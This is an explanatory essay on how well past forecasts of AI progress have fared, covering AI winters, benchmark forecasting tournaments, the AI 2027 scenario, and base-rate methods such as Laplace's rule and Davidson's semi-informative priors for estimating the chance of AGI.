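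Disappointment with such promises helped cause cuts to the field's funding more than once. After a 1954 demonstration of automatic translation from Russian, its developers expected to solve the problem in three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding ended. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and Britain cut its support to all but a few universities. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies found that rule-based systems were expensive to maintain. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

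The famous optimists may not have been typical. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists. Most of them correctly predicted that human-level AI would not exist by 2014, but few people quote their forecasts.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as a miss (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). In 2025, Hinton said he had been thinking only of reading scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so even software that read them perfectly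 would not have made the profession obsolete.

Forecasts about self-driving cars failed on a larger scale. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to go beyond famous quotations by using a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, taking the middle of any range.

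They tested two popular theories about why experts do badly. One was that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because, of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other theory was that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, which is near enough to make a researcher's work sound important but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong soon. The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33.

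A spreadsheet mistake led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts and laypeople made almost identical predictions. Grace discovered the mistake and reported it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and both men acknowledged it. Their data did not record who was an expert, and the column they used to separate the groups seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert opinion. As a result, Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist who quoted Minsky, was counted as an expert.

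Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the predictors' actual occupations.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Forecasts differed a good deal between groups, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

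Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these had put AI about as far ahead as the later ones did, and suspected that the later predictors were making the same mistake. That is a fair warning, but until human-level AI exists, a predicted date can be shown to be too early and not too late. A 1970 prediction that it would take until 2100 may also have been badly wrong, but nobody can know yet. Forecasts of narrower abilities are more useful for comparing the two kinds of error, because many of those abilities have now arrived.

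### Forecasts that were too slow

Go was long the standard example of a game that computers couldn't play well, because it has too many possible moves to search the way chess programs do. Soon after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years later.

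The Go forecasts came from only a few enthusiasts, but formal tournaments have since recorded many people's forecasts in advance. In 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of math contest problems that his group had published. At the time, the best model got 6.9 percent of them right. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, but it was 50.3 percent. They had not expected AI to pass 50 percent until 2025.

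Google published the winning result on the day of the deadline. The previous record was still about 7 percent, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. When scores jump like this, a single deadline is a poor test of a forecast. But the forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier. They expected a score of 57 percent, and the best model scored about 68. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower at classifying images that someone had altered to fool the model.

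Steinhardt doubted that the forecasters had been careless. He had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Even their forecast for 2026 gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 percent.

Some forecasters did better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH record had reached 69.6 percent, slightly below the middle of his own forecast. He ranked himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus about equal first, followed by AI experts from another tournament, that tournament's superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in scored forecasting contests), and the forecasters he had originally hired. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a ranking, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts. Still, these results fit Armstrong and Sotala's point that experts do best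 when they quickly learn whether they were right. Benchmark forecasters find out within a year or two, but people who predict the date of human-level AI may never find out.

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes known so far. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results that AI went on to achieve. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

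| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, in July 2025. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a chance for all four outcomes together that is about 65 times the superforecasters'. This overstates the experts' advantage, because the four outcomes depended on the same advances in language models and were likely to happen together.

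The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### Mathematics

The largest known error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By the summer of 2026, people had solved only one. In December 2024, the AI researcher Katja Grace surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey was the fourth in a series that AI Impacts' *FAQ* traces back to 2016. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median estimate was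 that AI would not solve a problem of this rank until about 2054.

It took 21 months, until September 8, 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations break down and produce infinite speeds, which the prize rules accept as an answer. A computer has checked the proof, and according to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, but even by Buckmaster's account, AI reached such problems decades before the researchers expected.

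More results soon followed. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists four long-standing problems that people had resolved with substantial help from AI by late November. Besides OpenAI's result, these are a version of Navier–Stokes without the outside force; the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart; and the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about how the prime numbers are distributed.

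Forecasters still expected much slower progress in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts, reported a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and a 10 percent chance that it would by the end of 2027. The experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30. Todd, who joined the panel that August, gave 7 percent for the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

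Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar distinction between progress by grind, which takes steady work and money, and progress by insight. They thought grind was fairly predictable and insight was not, citing the Riemann hypothesis as a problem whose solution date nobody could estimate. The AI results suggest that some problems that seemed to need human insight can be solved by an enormous amount of automated search and checking, or that machines can now supply the insight. Either way, progress on such problems depends partly on compute and better models, so it can be faster than the history of human attempts would suggest.

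The implications of the results for general intelligence are less clear. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now say that of course AI can do this, and name some new feat that would change their minds. His complaint is fair against anyone who set that test and then dropped it.

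But a milestone can also come early because it was a poor test of general intelligence. Newell and Simon thought that a machine able to play chess well would have captured something central to human intelligence. Deep Blue then beat the world champion by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. The systems behind the mathematical results are far more general, since closely related models also write software and answer questions about medicine. Even so, a proof is unusually easy to check, and METR has found AI much weaker at work that needs judgment. That these results came early is therefore much stronger evidence about work that is easy to check than about the other work AGI would have to do.

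### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd published his comparison of forecasts in October 2026, eighteen months after making the case for AGI by 2030. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He thought the overly optimistic forecasts had come mostly from company leaders, and that these were only slightly too optimistic.

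Another set of forecasts comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 respondents with what happened by the end of 2025. The respondents were unusually worried about AI and optimistic about its pace, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

The table combines the main figures from the two. FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. LiveCodeBench Pro contains hard problems from programming contests, Cybench tests hacking skills, and OSWorld tests the ability to do simple tasks on a computer.

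| Measure | Forecast by | For end of | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI Digest survey | 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI Digest survey | 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | AI Digest survey | 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | AI Digest survey | 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
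| METR's 80% time horizon | Most of the expert panel | 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Todd | 2026 | 6 hours | on track in October 2026 |
| Yearly revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey | 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they multiply a recent month or so of income up to a full year.

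The FrontierMath forecasts show how much a forecast can depend on the latest result. The best score was 2 percent until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 24 percent. The AI Digest survey was open at the time. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who responded before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher figures, which helped bring the survey's final median so close to the actual result.

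Todd blames his errors on two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought about test scores in the wrong units. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is comparable to one from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will predict far too little progress until the model has solved about half the test.

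The errors on revenue had a simpler cause. Most of the AI Digest's respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Todd may have overcorrected, since he predicted $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks that is probably too high.

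His scoring is not neutral, because he has argued for years that AGI could come soon. The forecasts from his 2025 article were also informal, and he graded them himself. He judged about three to be on track and three or four to be too slow. His formal forecasts are better evidence. Of the five he counts, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, revised a forecast within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the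 true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, but its two trends imply only 35 to 60 hours by early December, so the January forecast may prove more accurate than the correction. Cotra also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December.

### Company leaders and AI 2027

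Todd says that when the heads of AI companies predicted something within six months, anyone who assumed it would take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. For example, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed because it had not come true by the end of the year. By mid-2026, though, AI was doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

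The same website had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and four of them were misses. Besides Hinton's and Amodei's, the misses were Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The forecast of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad was the one success. Five forecasts chosen for their fame can't give a reliable success rate. Altman did well with another forecast, that systems producing novel insights would arrive in 2026.

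The boldest of these forecasts is still unresolved. In January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. If this two-to-three-year forecast slips by as much as Todd's rule allows, the date could be as late as the start of 2034. The rule may not hold over such long periods, and it clearly fails for older forecasts such as Musk's million robotaxis.

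The AI Futures Project gave critics many more predictions to check. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating programming and then rapidly becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group chose that year because the lead author considered it the most likely one, not because they thought an earlier and a later date equally likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events should move more slowly about four times in five.

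AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, though its yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

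The group arrived at 65 percent by sorting the predictions by subject before averaging, because seven of the 15 were about compute. A plain average would have given 75 percent. The score for time horizons also depended on which forecast progress was measured against. Progress matched the group's model almost exactly, but was only two-thirds as fast as its published curve, which contained an error.

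Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which have little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world. By the group's own estimate, AI's speedup of AI research was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted for that point, mainly because the group now thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than it had assumed when writing the scenario.

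In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. By September, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario. In November, METR's findings at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in February AI's help with research had been among the measures furthest behind. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, but if it is right, a scenario that its authors considered fast is now roughly accurate on the measure most important to its argument.

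### Which questions get scored

Forecasters mostly score predictions about things that are easy to measure, such as benchmark results. Benchmarks are also the measures on which AI is most likely to do well, because researchers design new ones around tasks that current models fail but might soon manage, and companies then train models to do better on them. Many benchmark scores also start close to zero, so a forecast has much more room to be too low than too high. When the score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 percent, for example, a forecast of 12.7 percent could be too high by at most about 6 points but too low by as much as 87.

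The misses are also correlated. When reasoning models suddenly made AI better at mathematics and programming, dozens of forecasts turned out wrong at once, so those misses should not count as dozens of separate pieces of evidence that people underestimate AI.

Forecasts look more balanced across a more varied set of questions. For Grace's first survey, in 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, including academic ones such as writing a high school essay and more practical ones such as folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what had happened by 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had surprised the public. AI could write essays by then but still couldn't fold laundry, and the article judged that the researchers had been "just right" overall.

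Revenue is the hardest of the recent surprises to dismiss, because no company can train a model to do well on it as it can on a benchmark, and people usually pay for things they find useful. The podcaster Patel has remarked that models are becoming impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful at the slower rate predicted by doubters. Epoch AI thinks its results largely support him, except possibly on revenue. But even $100 billion a year is less than half a percent of the US economy, so revenue can far exceed forecasts and still hardly show in national statistics.

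Forecasts that AI would have small effects on society have mostly held up. Like most forecasters, Todd expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP, and by October 2026 it had not. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. The share of work done with AI reached 5.7 percent by the end of 2025, a little higher than most of the expert panel's forecasts, which were around 4 percent.

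These successes required little skill. Most large economic statistics change slowly, so someone who always predicts no great change will usually be right. In the 2022 tournament, the individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee a real break in the economy. The successes still count against people who predicted large effects by now, as Simon, Hinton and Altman did.

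Accuracy over a year or two doesn't show who is right about AGI either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Some people who expect HLMI later also expect rapid progress on benchmarks, but think benchmarks have little to do with the rest of human work.

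## What do base rates say about the chance of AGI?

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. A couple planning a new kitchen could add up the time each job should take, or they could ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the second method the outside view. It often gives a better estimate because the neighbours' times include delays that the couple wouldn't think to plan for.

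AGI has never been built, so forecasters have estimated its base rate from the years of failed attempts, the history of other technologies, the persistence of trends, and past changes in economic growth. They have reached very different answers.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. The answer can't be 100 percent, since three sunrises would not justify certainty. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then

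(N + 1)/(N + 2)

This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if the observer adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

To apply Laplace's rule of succession to AGI, we count each year without it as a failure. After n failures, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next year brings success. If serious work began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, there had been 70 failures by the end of 2026, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72. For a longer period, we multiply the chances of failure in each year and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a chance of k/(n + k + 1) for success within k years. For the ten years from 2027 through 2036, that is 10/81, or 12.3 percent.

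Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the same calculation from the end of 2020 and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. It defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition covers more mental work than the usual one but no physical work.

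Davidson thought 20 percent was too high. Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, so anyone who had used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance for the first decade falls to 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99 percent.

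### A lower starting chance

Davidson's remedy was to choose the first year's chance, 1/F, using common sense and history. After n failures, the chance of success next year becomes

1/(F + n)

and the chance within k years becomes k/(F + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2. A forecaster who picks an F of 300 is saying, in effect, that the field had an even chance of success in its first 299 years.

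| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance for 2027, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,070 | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the estimate of someone who began at one in two, but barely change that of someone who began at one in 300. A person who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it hasn't arrived in seventy years. Failure so far therefore can't justify a very low estimate by itself. Anyone who puts the ten-year chance below 1 percent must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

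Davidson chose F by looking at four reference classes:

- *Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.* He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he assumed only a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which gives an F of about 300. More optimistic assumptions gave 50, and 3,000 was the highest value he found defensible.
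- *Technologies that transformed work and society.* He counted two in all of history and assumed that their chance of arriving in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This puts the first year's chance below 1 in 130.
- *Other transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build now.* If there are ten of them, a high chance for each would imply a flood of revolutions every decade. To avoid this, he kept the chance below 1 in 100.
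- *Famous mathematical conjectures.* Mathematicians had solved about one in 170 of the open ones each year.

He favoured values of F between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess, and called all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures had the best data but seemed to him the least like AGI. Their base rate is also out of date, because it describes human mathematicians, and AI helped to resolve several famous problems in 2026.

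The starting date matters less than it might seem. With an F of 100, Davidson's estimate for 2036 was 8.9 percent if the count began in 1956 and 12 percent if it began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would cut the estimate to 0.22 percent if every year counted equally. But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less progress than a year does now. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 5000 BC start gave 4 to 5 percent.

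He also had to decide how quickly failures should lower the estimate. If the initial guess is 1 in F, his formula lowers it to 1/(F + n/v) after n years of failure, where a larger v means more confidence in the initial guess. Starting from 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers the chance to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1, 1 in 200 if v is 1, and 1 in 110 if v is 10. He thought the first drop was too large and the last too small, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

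A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, called the method useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success we could use to estimate that of later ones. Research is indeed not a series of lottery draws, but Davidson replied to this kind of objection that the draws are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his method's.

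A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't account for how close AI now is to AGI. Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were nowhere near general human ability. Lowering the estimates for that reason is harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents can do software tasks that take people a day or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

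A year of research by a few dozen people in the 1950s was a much smaller attempt than a year of research today. Davidson therefore also defined an attempt as a 1 percent increase in all the research ever done on AI. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of attempts, and that number is higher when growth is faster.

American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3 percent a year, and Davidson used this as the normal rate. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year. At that pace, each calendar year counts as about two and a half normal years. The sixteen years to 2036 then count as about 40, and the 64 failed years as about 159. With F at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

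40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8 percent

instead of 4 percent. Fast growth adds to the failures as well as to the future attempts, so the chance only doubles. If we repeat the calculation from the end of 2026, the chance within ten years rises from 2.6 percent to about 5 percent.

Davidson's other unit was a 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run. He started from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956. By 2020, computing had become a hundred billion times cheaper and OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train, so the largest run had grown by nearly 18 powers of ten without producing AGI. He expected it to grow by another 3.3 powers of ten by 2036 if spending on a run reached $100 million, or 6.3 if it reached $100 billion. If a forecaster's initial scepticism was small compared with this record of failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is the new growth divided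 by the total growth since 1956. That gives 16 percent for the lower spending figure (3.3 out of 21) and 26 percent for the higher one (6.3 out of 24).

The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. The last row combines the three units and, in the central case, starts with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
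|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 percent more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 percent more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

His combined estimate for 2100 was only 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 35.

Compute has grown much faster than he assumed for his lower figure. At about fourfold a year, the long-run rate that Todd and others cite, the largest run would have grown by 3.3 powers of ten by early 2026, ten years earlier than he assumed. AGI did not arrive, so this growth now counts as failure. Another ten years at the same pace would add six powers of ten to the 21 so far, which gives a chance of up to 22 percent. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only because its price kept falling, the ceiling would be about 8 percent. A later starting date would raise both ceilings, since less of the past growth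 would count as failure.

### Do trends last?

People who expect AGI soon can also cite base rates, one of which is that technological trends usually continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each technology, they went through every possible past year, measured the average change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed that it would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, which they compared with the actual costs.

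In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a straight line but also receives a random push each year, and the pushes accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the accumulated pushes. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, because a small mistake in the slope throws the forecast off by more the further ahead it goes.

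Suppose a forecast based on seven years of data is typically wrong by a factor of two after one year. The formula then implies a typical error of a factor of 2.8 after two years and 6.7 after five. METR's time horizon has doubled every six and a half months over the long run. At that rate, an error of a factor of 6.7 shifts the date of reaching a given level by about a year and a half.

The errors in the real forecasts grew at about the predicted rate. Farmer and Lafond found several clear cases where a trend changed suddenly, but concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For example, the method gave only a 5 percent chance that solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year, would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

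These results are somewhat too favourable to AI forecasters. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Among the rest, the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable, and METR's time horizon has grown faster than any of them improved. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. The price of a solar panel is also much simpler to extrapolate than the ability to do a job.

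An even simpler rule uses nothing but a trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed it in 1993, reasoning that an observer is unlikely to be looking at a special moment. If we come across something at a random point in its life, there is a 50 percent chance that we are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long again. More generally, the chance that something of age a will last at least another t years is

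a/(a + t)

Astral Codex Ten applies this reasoning, which it calls Lindy's law, to the growth of AI since 2019. A seven-year-old trend has a 78 percent chance of lasting two more years (7/9). By the same formula, it has a 58 percent chance of lasting five more and a 41 percent chance of lasting ten. If we count from late 2024, when reasoning models sped up progress, the faster trend has only an even chance of lasting another two years.

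Gott's usual version gives a 95 percent range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times it. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that the rule was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose time in office had been settled, or 94.6 percent. That is impressive, but the ranges are so wide that they are rarely useful. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when Gott made the predictions, so the rule gave him between three days and about thirteen and a half years more, although the two-term limit already meant he could serve less than eight.

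The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott's rule contains "a grain of truth" but applies less widely than Gott believed. To test it, he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. Gott expects the rule to work for the whole group but agrees that it would be wrong to apply it only to the youngest or the oldest. An old dog does not have an even chance of doubling its age, because we know how long dogs live. We also know something about what sustains AI progress, including how fast spending can grow, and that knowledge should count for more than the trend's age.

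Gott also warns against using the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin and so have not arrived at a random moment. The same problem applies to people who study AI trends, who are paying attention because progress has been unusually fast.

The rule can also support the view that AGI is not close. By the end of 2026, AI researchers had gone 70 years without AGI, so the rule gives an 87.5 percent chance (70/80) that they will go another ten without it, and a 12.5 percent chance that AGI will arrive in that time. Laplace's rule gives almost the same estimate. This is consistent with the 41 percent chance that rapid progress will last another ten years, since progress could continue that long without reaching AGI.

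### Changes in the growth of the world economy

A common objection to predictions of AGI is that it would change the world too much to be plausible. Some economists answer that changes on this scale have happened before. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Period | Output doubled every |
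|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Growth in each period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If growth sped up by the same factor again, output would double every week or two. Hanson thought this could plausibly happen within a century, perhaps through machines that replace most human labour.

But three periods contain only two changes, too few to generalise from with much confidence. When Hanson assumed that the industrial period would bring as much growth as farming or hunting had, his calculation put the next change in 1976 or 1996, which had already passed. The 6.3-year doubling time is also the rate that the fitted curve was approaching. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years at the time, and it then took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

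In a study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modelled world output since 10,000 BCE as hyperbolic growth, a single accelerating curve, with random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. When the model is fitted to the whole series, output reaches infinity in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman took this as a sign that an economy which can invest in new technology is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy did both in quick succession.

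Roodman's model fits the distant past better than the last two centuries. It underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates growth since 1990. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend. The early growth figures are mostly educated guesses. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman doubted that we learn more from elaborate mathematics than from informal debate when the data are so bad.

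This history is good evidence that the growth rate of the last century could change, but much weaker evidence about when. The rate has changed twice in about 12,000 years, with farming and with industry, which gives a chance of one in 6,000 each year. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the same two events gave a limit of one in 130. The second figure is more sensible because the first assumes that a change is as likely in 2027 as in any year of the Stone Age. But the two figures differ 46-fold, so this history can settle little about when the next change will come.

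### The record of failed claims

Sceptics use a simpler base rate, the record of past predictions. Since the 1950s, people have predicted that human-level AI was close, and every prediction whose deadline has passed was wrong. Fifteen of the dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected had failed by 2012. If we treat each of these as an attempt and apply Laplace's rule, the next prediction has a 1 in 17 chance of being right, or about 6 percent.

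Every past claim that AGI was near has been wrong, but this is weaker evidence against new claims than it seems, because the record would be the same if AGI were about to arrive. These failures also aren't separate evidence from the 70 years without AGI, since the claims failed because AGI didn't arrive in those years.

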